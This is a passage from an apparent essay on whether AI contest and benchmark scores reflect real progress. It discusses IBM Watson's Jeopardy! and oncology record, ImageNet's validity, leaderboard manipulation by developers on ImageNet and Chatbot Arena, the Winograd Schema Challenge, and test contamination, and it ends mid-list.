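Counting shared words, the sort of crude trick Levesque complained about, does not distinguish the president from the man he pardoned here, but the grammatical comparison does. DeepQA used both kinds of method and learned from old clues when to rely on each. This took two hours per question on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores and cut the time to between two and six seconds.

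### Knowing when to stay silent

Ferrucci and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of attempted questions that a system gets right, against the share of questions it attempts. Suppose a system knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. If its confidence is perfect, it ranks those 40 above all the others, so when it attempts its best 50 it gets 40 right, a precision of 80 percent. If its confidence is worthless, it will get only about 20 of any 50 right. The two systems know the same amount, but only one of them could win at *Jeopardy!*

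IBM's older question-answering system, after four weeks of adaptation, got 13 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues right. Even on the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident, its precision was only 47 percent. Winning human players typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues with 85 to 95 percent precision, and Jennings averaged 62 percent with 92 percent precision. By 2010 Watson could answer 70 percent of the clues with about 85 percent precision. This comparison favors Watson a little, because the human figures include only clues on which the winner beat two opponents to the buzzer, and Watson had no opponents in these tests.

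The tests, which used more than 2,000 clues the team had not seen, are much better evidence of Watson's ability than the televised match it won in February 2011. Ferrucci and colleagues had written before the match that one or two games would not be statistically meaningful and that a few large bets could decide the winner.

Watson's most famous mistake also misled viewers. The last clue of one game, in the category "U.S. Cities", was about a city with airports named after a Second World War hero and a battle, and Watson answered Toronto. Gianchandani reports that its confidence was 14 percent. Watson would normally have stayed silent, but every contestant has to answer the final clue. The engineers had tried forcing answers to fit the category, but that caused other mistakes. For example, Watson missed a clue about Ramadan when they restricted answers about months to the usual twelve.

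The team had spent many months programming methods from published papers and found that they rarely helped in a complete system. After adopting DeepQA in late 2007, the researchers tested changes on the whole system, running more than 5,500 experiments in three years. This was close to the controlled testing Hooker had wanted. But a change had to raise the score to get into the next version, so the team learned more about what worked than about why. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged that each scoring program deserved its own paper explaining how it worked and what effect it had.

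### From one quiz to another

Before the match, IBM tested whether its system could also answer questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search and question-answering systems. TREC questions are much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues, and entrants had a week to answer 500 of them.

In 2008 DeepQA answered about 35 percent of the TREC questions correctly without any changes. The researchers then spent a few weeks adding some components from two older systems built for TREC, and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions. Accuracy rose above 60 percent, while both older systems had scored below 50 percent. When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, accuracy was 51 percent before adaptation and 67 percent after.

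The rise from 35 to 51 percent suggests that two years of work aimed mainly at *Jeopardy!* had improved Watson's performance on another kind of question. Gianchandani reports that, according to Ferrucci, several parts of the system also beat published results on standard measures, including the part that detects relations between people, places and things. So the contest advanced research on question answering. But in both years Watson gained a lot from retraining, which required TREC questions with known answers.

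IBM next applied Watson to medicine, starting with another quiz. In Doctor's Dilemma, medical trainees compete to answer questions such as which gene's mutations cause a particular inherited disease. IBM ran its *Jeopardy!* system unchanged on 188 new questions from the competition, then gave it medical reference works and trained it on 5,000 other questions. In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) presented this work as part of a plan for a system to support doctors' decisions.

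William Hersh, a medical informatics researcher, reviewed the results in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine* (2013). The baseline system included the right answer in its top ten for 49 percent of questions, and the fully adapted system did so for 77 percent. This is an easier standard than *Jeopardy!*, which allows only one answer. Hersh complained that the researchers had not compared Watson with other search tools, published the 188 questions, or tested whether Watson helped a doctor. They did give three sample questions, and when Hersh typed them into Google, the top result contained the right answer every time.

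### From quiz questions to patients

Quiz questions are about established facts, which usually appear in many texts. The answer to a question about a patient may depend on one line in one medical record, and doctors may disagree about the best treatment even when they have all the facts.

IBM's early publicity made this difference easy to overlook. The day after the match, IBM advertised that it was exploring uses in health care, finance and law. In a May 2011 demonstration described by Medical Xpress (2011), Watson received clues about a fictional patient with an eye problem and diagnosed Lyme disease with 73 percent confidence. "You can't fool Watson," said Herbert Chase, a professor at Columbia University's medical school. He later withdrew as an adviser because IBM's marketing of the technology disappointed him, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *IBM Has a Watson Dilemma* (2018).

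The best-known failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which began working with IBM in 2012 on a system to read patients' records and recommend treatments. The hospital shelved it in 2016. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported that a University of Texas audit had found that the project cost $62.1 million and that the hospital had skirted purchasing rules. The audit was a review of procurement, though people often cite it as proof that Watson failed. The university was still looking for partners to try similar technology, and Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* notes that it had not ruled out IBM.

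Lynda Chin, who had led the project, gave better evidence about the technology in STAT's 2017 investigation, *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to extract information from records full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes, which she said was much harder than people had expected. The hospital also changed its record system during the project, which cut Watson off from the patient data.

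Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, IBM's main cancer product, by specifying how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. The program also searched the medical literature, which was the part most like the quiz system, but STAT found that this search only supplied supporting studies and that the recommendations came from the training the doctors gave it. A South Korean surgeon said that the program sometimes recommended a drug for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had.

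### What agreement with doctors can show

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. The program sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea that compared Watson's ratings with the choices of panels of cancer specialists. Watson rated the panel's choice "recommended" or "for consideration" for 81.5 percent of patients, but "recommended" for only 52.7 percent. In late-stage stomach cancer, the panel's choice fell in the top two categories for only 42 percent, though that figure was based on just 43 patients.

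An older style of program could do about as well. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports that the Lung Cancer Assistant, which applied rules from treatment guidelines, matched doctors' recorded choices exactly in 57 percent of cases and at least partly in 79 percent. The patients and the definitions of a match were different, so these figures do not show which program was better, but they suggest that a hospital could get this level of agreement without Watson.

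When Watson disagreed with doctors, it was not necessarily wrong. A Danish hospital that agreed with Watson in only about 33 percent of cases decided not to buy it, and its doctors thought the program relied too much on American studies. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that cost was the main reason for disagreement in one review from China. Watson could also agree with doctors and still be wrong if they had chosen a poor treatment.

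Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) used a better test in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. They compared 313 pairs of treatments, each pairing Watson's recommendation with what doctors at a Bangkok hospital had actually done. Where the two differed, a panel of cancer specialists judged both without knowing which was Watson's.

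| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical, or both acceptable | 219 |
| Only Watson's treatment unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctors' treatment unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The panel rejected Watson's treatment in 24 percent of pairs and the doctors' in 15 percent. Some of the researchers worked for IBM, which makes the unflattering result more credible. But "acceptable" meant consistent with that hospital's own practices, which gave its doctors an advantage. The study did not track whether patients lived longer or had fewer side effects. In 2017, STAT found no completed study of Watson's effect on doctors or patients, although more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it.

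### The wrong contest or the wrong promises?

One explanation for the disappointing results is that IBM's approach to *Jeopardy!* didn't suit cancer treatment. DeepQA had learned to weigh evidence by training on thousands of old questions with known answers, and cancer treatment has no such answer key. STAT's reporters watched three specialists train Watson to treat bladder cancer. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the specialists had little evidence for any of the options but still had to tell the program what to recommend. Recommendations also change. Guidelines for advanced lung cancer changed within a week of one conference presentation, and the lead trainer admitted that updating Watson was a struggle.

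Members of the original team recognised part of the problem. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) wrote in *WatsonPaths* that some important applications do not involve the short factual questions suited to Watson's passage-matching methods. They designed a new system for questions that describe a whole scenario and require inference.

Watson was of some use, though, when a medical task resembled the quiz. According to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), cancer specialists at the University of North Carolina and IBM's engineers struggled to understand each other for about a year. The specialists then had Watson search thousands of papers for mentions of gene mutations and compare these with a patient's genetic profile. It sometimes found treatments the doctors might have missed. IBM turned this into a product but discontinued it at the end of 2020.

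The other explanation is that IBM sold far more than its researchers had built. Lohr reports that Ferrucci warned business colleagues to be careful what they promised. He told them that Watson could predict answers to trivia questions from word patterns but might well fail a second-grade reading test. "It wasn't the marketing message," he recalled. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended starting with narrow tests, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. Ginni Rometty, then the chief executive, called health care IBM's "moon shot".

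Ferrucci also had medical ambitions for Watson, so the salespeople were not solely to blame. His 2010 slides showed a system ranking diagnoses from a patient's whole history, and after the match he wrote that his team was working on a machine to diagnose patients and evaluate treatments. But he wanted it to ask doctors for missing information, show them its evidence and leave the decision to them. He left IBM in 2012.

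IBM's defenders said that critics expected too much too soon. In IBM's *Watson Health* (2018), a senior vice president accused some reporters of distorting and ignoring facts about the company's progress. Rob Thomas, who later ran the Watson business, told Lohr that "innovation is always a process." The program also had benefits. Some doctors told STAT that it saved them time. A Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, where the alternative was treatment by a generalist, followed its advice almost every time.

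Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, argued that Watson did not need a clinical trial before going on sale, since nobody runs randomised trials of parachutes. The comparison is poor because anyone can see what happens without a parachute, while it was far from obvious that Watson's advice was better than a local doctor's. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018) summarises a STAT report on internal IBM documents that showed erroneous recommendations.

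Overselling probably explains why hospitals bought Watson before anyone knew whether it helped patients. The differences between a quiz and a clinic better explain why years of further work did not fix it. The researchers learned something about question answering from *Jeopardy!*, but the contest also contributed to the overselling, because the North Carolina doctors had seen Watson on television and wrongly assumed it was an answer machine.

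The sale of Watson Health suggests that health care had been a bad investment for IBM, but it was not a test of DeepQA. IBM had spent more than $4 billion buying companies with medical data, billing records and scans. In January 2022 it agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022), reportedly for more than $1 billion. The deal did not include Watson's core AI technology, as Ridley (2022) notes in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*.

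### What question answering kept

Ferrucci and colleagues expected DeepQA's ability to absorb new methods to be a lasting contribution, and IBM built on the system for a while. *Watson Discovery Advisor* (Beller, Katz and colleagues, 2016) describes a descendant of the quiz system for use in industry. Its builders needed suitable training questions, had to adapt it to each new field, and improved it by reviewing its errors by hand. The TREC experiments had already shown how much results depended on this kind of work.

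Elsewhere, researchers kept the basic plan of searching a large collection of text and then looking for an answer in the best passages. This plan predated Watson, as earlier TREC systems had worked in much the same way. But the researchers replaced the large set of separately designed scoring programs and most of the hand-written rules with neural networks trained to read the passages. Watson had about 6,000 such rules for analysing questions. Large language models can now answer many quiz questions without searching, though developers often add a search step to keep answers current and let users check the sources.

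Watson's practice of withholding low-confidence answers did not become standard. *Jeopardy!* deducts money for a wrong answer, but many later benchmarks score both a wrong answer and no answer as zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

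## Was progress on ImageNet progress in computer vision?

The kind of network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 soon spread through computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, whereas IBM never got its quiz machine to work well in hospitals. ImageNet is therefore one of the best examples for defenders of contests. Researchers have also gone to unusual lengths to find out what its scores meant.

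ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet's makers wanted to cover most English nouns with tens of millions of pictures that people had checked. By August 2014 they had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories. The yearly contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010. The ImageNet organisers' goal was to estimate what a photograph contains "for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation". A program that could do this would let someone search unlabelled photographs for whippets, for example.

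### How the photographs got their labels

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the general to the specific. They entered the names of each category into several image search engines, which returned at most about a thousand pictures per query. To get more, they added related words, as in "whippet dog", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

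They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to say whether each picture showed the object, and added a picture to the collection only if enough workers agreed. Five workers might be enough to settle whether a cat is Burmese, and fewer could settle whether it is a cat. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels.

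Each picture has only one label, even if it shows several things. A program that answers "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple is marked wrong if the label is "strawberry". The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture. The *top-5 error* is the share of pictures for which all five guesses are wrong, and *top-1 accuracy* is the share for which the first guess is right. The organisers also tried a score that treated mistaking a dog for a ship as worse than mistaking one breed of dog for another. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures.

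A program can be marked wrong even when all five of its guesses are plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture of a dog sitting on a street, for which a program guesses two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. They also cite an estimate that about 20 percent of ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the total to 120 breeds, so a top score required distinguishing far more breeds than most people can.

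### What was new in 2012

The winners in 2010 and 2011 described each picture using features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and trained a fairly simple program on the descriptions. AlexNet worked from the raw colour values and learned its own features. Its top-5 error was 16.4 percent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), or 15.3 percent for a version trained on extra pictures. The runner-up's error was 26.2 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for the 2010 winner, so two years of work on designed features had gained only about two points.

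AlexNet's builders scaled up a 1989 design, trained it on graphics cards, and used a new technique called *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one part. *Academic competitions* (2023) concludes that the contest was a catalyst and a solid test bed for AlexNet and the designs that followed, but did not provoke them. This probably gives the organisers too little credit, because such a large network also needed the many labelled pictures they supplied.

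The winning error rate fell to 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5 percent wrong, so people began to call the networks "superhuman". The networks labelled these pictures more accurately than a person, but whether they saw better depends on how well the pictures and labels test vision.

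### New photographs, same order

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros warned that image collections have recognisable biases, such as which objects they include and how people photographed those objects. Programs trained on one early collection could barely recognise objects in another, as Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) note in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* ImageNet was much larger and more varied, but nobody knew how well its scores would predict performance on other pictures.

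Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, started with the easiest case, a new test set of 10,000 pictures made by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took the pictures from Flickr, from about the same period as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them under similar instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's top-1 accuracy dropped from 83 to 72 percent, and its top-5 accuracy from 96 to 90 percent. The top-5 drop was equal to about five years of progress.

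But the models stayed in nearly the same order. AlexNet came 64th on both test sets, and the model that had been first came third.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test pictures than older models did. If researchers had tuned their models to the old pictures, as some suspected, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had probably been tuned the most. Accuracy on the new pictures was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, so a model ten points better on the old pictures was about eleven points better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

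They thought the likelier cause was the choice of pictures. For each one they knew what share of workers had accepted it as an example of its category, and they used these shares to make three test sets from the same pool:

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers accepting them | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the shares in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
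| Only pictures that at least 70% accepted | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The pictures that most workers accepted | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed wrong labels from all three sets, yet accuracy varied by about 14 points from one set to another. That difference is as large as the spread in accuracy among almost all the networks developed since AlexNet.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that much of the 11.7-point drop came from a statistical bias. When only about ten workers judge a picture, some doubtful pictures get more votes than they deserve, so selecting pictures by votes will include some of them. Measuring the votes again and correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points unexplained.

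Recht and colleagues also gave a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the networks' ranking. Each picture has a difficulty and each network has a skill, *s*, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose σ is 1 and two networks have skills of 1.0 and 1.4. They score 76 and 84 percent when μ is 0, and 64 and 74 percent on harder pictures, with μ at 0.5. Both scores fall, but the better network stays ahead and loses slightly less, as happened with the real test sets.

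The researchers did not present this as the true explanation. It assumes that each network's skill is a single number, which may be reasonable for pictures collected in the same way. But if one network is better at recognising dogs and another at reading medical scans, a new set of pictures could reverse their ranking.

### Carry-over to other pictures

Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 networks on 12 other image collections, including food, flowers, pets and aircraft. When they kept what each network had learned from ImageNet and trained only a simple classifier on top, the correlation between the networks' ImageNet accuracy and their average performance elsewhere was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.96 when they let the whole network continue learning on the new pictures, and 0.55 when they trained the same designs from scratch. For collections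 with at least 10,000 training pictures, the from-scratch correlation was 0.86.

Four common training choices changed a network's ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But when researchers reused the network's learned features outside ImageNet, these choices affected performance about as much as switching from the worst network to the best. Someone choosing training settings by ImageNet score alone could easily have picked ones that worked poorly elsewhere.

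Like ImageNet, all 12 collections came from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) therefore chose six with other sources and practical uses. They adapted 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 percent, to each task. The table shows how much performance improved for each ten-point gain in ImageNet accuracy, among networks that already scored above 70 percent. Each task has its own measure, which the researchers put on a scale of 0 to 100.

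| Task | Gain per ten points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Naming animals photographed by automatic cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

The satellite result means little, because almost every network already scored above 98.5 percent. The eye disease result is more informative, because there was plenty of room to improve. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades, the winner of a public contest on these images had scored 0.936. Fang and colleagues improved their results by using larger images, extra data and altered copies of the training pictures, and got 0.896 from a network called ResNet-50. Two networks that do better on ImageNet did no better here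 with similar changes, scoring 0.896 and 0.890.

ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on these tasks much better when the weakest networks are included. So the large early improvements carried over widely, while many of the later ones helped mainly with pictures from the web.

Another possibility is that a different contest would have favoured different networks. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this with a collection that also has 1,000 categories and about 1,000 pictures in each, but shares no categories with ImageNet. They used captions to choose the pictures from a huge web crawl, and nobody checked the labels. The two collections look so different that a network could identify which one a picture came from 97 percent of the time.

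Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine network designs on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet to one published in 2022. They already knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, so they set strict limits on tuning in advance to avoid nudging the results toward that ranking. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order. Their relative improvements over AlexNet were also almost the same on both datasets.

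This is strong evidence that ImageNet's particular pictures did not determine which of these nine designs performed best. But all nine were already successful. Researchers may have abandoned other designs because they scored badly on ImageNet, and the experiment cannot show how those would have done on ImageNot. Like ImageNet's, ImageNot's pictures come from the web, so the result is compatible with Fang and colleagues' findings about medical and scientific images.

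### Fur, skin and labelling habits

A ranking does not show what a network uses to recognise an object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested people and networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. For a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a standard network's top answer was "Indian elephant", with 63.9 percent confidence. Networks trained on ImageNet relied strongly on texture, whereas people relied on shape.

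The researchers then trained the same design on a version of ImageNet with the original textures replaced by unrelated ones, and it learned to recognise objects by shape. The design therefore did not force the preference for texture, which came from the training pictures. Texture is probably a very useful clue in a contest with 120 breeds of dog. A network could keep climbing the ranking by getting better at distinguishing types of fur, and the score would not show that it recognised animals differently from how people do.

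ImageNet's pictures may also make recognition too easy. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt argue that the pictures are stereotypical because the workers looked at each one when deciding whether to keep it. A worker is more likely to accept a whippet standing in profile than a whippet partly hidden under a blanket. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on pictures selected by caption alone.

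ImageNet's labels also became a problem once the networks were good enough. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the test pictures and allowed more than one per picture. Among the weaker half of the models, a gain of one point on the old labels came with a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones. The relationship was weaker among the stronger models. Several models also matched the new labels better than ImageNet's own labels did.

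At that stage a network can improve its official score by learning the labellers' habits. Suppose pictures of mixed fruit are usually labelled "strawberry" because they turned up in searches for strawberries. A network that learns to put "strawberry" first will score higher without recognising fruit any better. Some of the late gains were real, but researchers could no longer use the official score to tell them apart from gains of this kind.

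### Did the contest displace the study of vision?

People have used ImageNet scores to answer three questions: which method is better, how well a method works, and how vision works. The scores were most useful for comparing methods, at least on photographs from the web. They were poor predictors of how well a network would work elsewhere, since the way researchers selected the pictures could change accuracy by 14 points. They were almost no help in explaining how vision works, and researchers had to design an experiment outside the contest to learn that networks relied on texture.

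The contest's organisers had not set out to explain vision, so it would be unfair to say the contest failed to do so. When Deng and colleagues introduced ImageNet in 2009, before the contest began, they also wrote about practical aims such as indexing and retrieving images. Unlike the early chess programmers, who had said they wanted to explain human thought, ImageNet's makers wanted programs that could label photographs, and the winning method did that.

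Some vision researchers wanted to explain how people see, and the contest could still have drawn them away from that question even though its organisers never asked it. Accuracy figures cannot show how many of them changed direction after 2012. But research on the question continued. The texture experiments compared people directly with networks the contest had made famous, so the contest also gave researchers something new to study.

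The contest more plausibly displaced part of its practical goal. Researchers spent years refining network designs for ImageNet after the refinements had stopped helping much with several medical and agricultural tasks. Fang and colleagues could not say whether the field had over-optimised for ImageNet, but they advised researchers to look directly for methods that help with such tasks.

### Counting mugs in 2026

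Leading AI models can now answer questions about pictures, but they still make visual mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

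That figure does not describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. An AI model sorted the errors by cause, but a second model arrived at almost the same share, 72 percent. Although 58 percent of the questions included a picture, the models must still have gone wrong on those at least about twice as often as on the others.

People did better on vision than on mathematics and following procedures, while the models did the opposite. Human testers, who answered a larger set of candidate questions, scored 84 percent on vision and 76 percent on mathematics and procedures. On the final set, the models averaged 83 percent on vision and 98 percent on mathematics and procedures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

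More reasoning helped much less with vision than with mathematics and procedures. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. When they raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. If a model has misread the picture, reasoning for longer from that misreading may not correct it.

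The exam results are compatible with real progress on ImageNet. The two largest groups of errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31 percent, and miscounting objects, at 23 percent. ImageNet's classification contest scored neither skill, though its organisers added separate contests for locating objects. A network could therefore beat a person at naming the objects in a photograph and still be much worse at locating or counting them.

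Models are now improving quickly at these tasks too. On the strict measure that requires all 16 answers to be right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 percent on vision, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2 percent.

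## Does a higher leaderboard rank mean a better model?

The order of the networks on ImageNet mostly held up on new photographs. Today's leaderboards rank commercial products, and the companies that sell them have some control over which versions are tested, how often they are tested and what they are trained on. A model can therefore rise in the ranking without getting better. Its developer may enter many versions and keep the highest score, the model may solve the test in a way the test's designers did not foresee, or its training data may have included the questions.

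### The best of many tries

Suppose ten equally good models are tested, and each score is the true accuracy plus an independent random error that follows a bell curve. The average of the ten scores will probably be close to the true accuracy, but the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. (A standard deviation measures how large the errors typically are.) With 200 models, the highest score will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The excess grows slowly because a new score raises the maximum only if it is higher than all the earlier ones.

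Developers can legitimately try many versions and choose the best, but if they report the score they used to choose it, that score will be too high on average. Testing the chosen version again on new questions removes this bias, because the errors in the new score did not affect the choice.

In May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu announced a top-5 error of 4.58 percent on ImageNet, ahead of Google's 4.82 percent. The organisers allowed two submissions a week. In June they reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, including more than 40 times in five days. They told the team not to submit again for a year, and Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

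The test had 100,000 pictures, so at an error rate near 4.7 percent, the standard deviation of a system's measured error rate is √(0.047 × 0.953 / 100,000), or about 0.067 percentage points. If the 200 systems had been equally good and their errors independent, the best measured error rate would have been about 0.18 points below the true rate by chance, which is three-quarters of Baidu's lead. But every submission was tested on the same pictures, and related networks tend to fail on the same ones. If the errors have correlation ρ, this gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 0.09 points.

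This calculation leaves out any gain from adjusting a system to the test between tries, so we can't tell from the numbers whether Baidu's system was better than Google's. They show why the organisers needed a limit on tries, since the leaders were competing over a quarter of a point.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Chance matters more when scores are noisier. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023 as an academic project, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

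The Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each competitor a single strength. It chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If two models have ratings *a* and *b*, the first should beat the second with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)). A model 100 points ahead should win about 64 percent of the time, and a model 17 points ahead about 52 percent. The formula also applies to models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C about 76 percent of the time. The method assumes that strength is one number and that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

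Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study because the Arena seemed to be showing one of those models less often than commercial rivals. They found that the Arena let some companies enter several versions of a model under code names, see how each one did, and publish only the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

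Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose model versions have an average rating of 1,200. In their summary, they report that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. In their detailed account, they report a gain of only about 50 points for twenty versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose from several versions.

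They also ran the experiment on the Arena itself, entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Then they entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The two identical models' ratings had margins of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and luck alone would add about 17 points to the top rating among ten identical models. So a gain of 100 points would require versions that voters like to different degrees.

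LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, emphasised this distinction in its reply. It called the simulation flawed and compared it to complaining that basketball's best three-point shooter has an unfair advantage because he comes from the same pool as the other players. It also said that developers who submit more models are not treating anyone else unfairly, and that it publishes scores only for models that developers release.

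The comparison is fair when the versions differ and the winner then collects new votes. It doesn't apply to the identical pair, whose 17-point gap was pure chance, and it doesn't address the complaint that only some companies seem to have known they could do this. The version that voters like best is also not necessarily best at anything else. In April 2025 Meta advertised a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place, but the rating belonged to an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. When the released version entered the Arena, it ranked 32nd.

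### Pronouns and common sense

The Winograd Schema Challenge is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who gave the original example in 1972. In his example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. "They" refers to the councillors in the first version and the demonstrators in the second, although the grammar is the same. Levesque and his colleagues wanted sentences that people find trivial but that a program could not solve from grammar or by counting which words occur together on the web. They expected that a program would have to reason from knowledge of how councillors and demonstrators behave.

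For some years the test was as hard as its designers had hoped. Guessing gets half the answers right, and the best entrant in a 2016 contest got 58 percent. Two years later researchers at Google tried a language model, which can assign a probability to any sentence. They replaced the pronoun with each of the two candidates and chose the more probable sentence. Given "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", they compared "the trophy is too big" with "the suitcase is too big". This method got about 64 percent right. In 2019 other researchers further trained a larger model on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems that they had paid people to write. That model got more than 90 percent right on the original test of 273 problems.

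Some of the original problems were easier than they looked. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so a program can pick the roof from word associations without following the story. Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that about 13 percent of the problems had this fault.

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the scoring to give credit only when a model solved both sentences of a pair. They also tested models without the extra training, to see what the models had already learned from ordinary text. Under these conditions several popular models did no better than chance. So the high scores of 2019 depended partly on practice with this kind of problem and partly on lenient scoring.

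Kocijan and colleagues, who included two of Levesque's original collaborators, accepted in 2023 that AI had defeated the Winograd Schema Challenge, but they did not think the winning systems had acquired common sense in general. A machine could solve the problems without much of the common sense that people use to solve them. The challenge's designers did not foresee this, although they had thought harder about construct validity than most.

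We can infer little about today's systems from their verdict on those of 2019. Leading models now routinely resolve such pronouns, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. They also rarely fail other written questions that people find easy. Critics now complain about a different kind of common sense. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

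### Questions seen in training

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. It is hard to avoid with public tests because developers train on so much text from the web. Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that MMLU includes questions from practice tests for graduate admissions and medical licensing, and that a popular mathematics benchmark came from contests on the web.

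Researchers have several ways to detect this:

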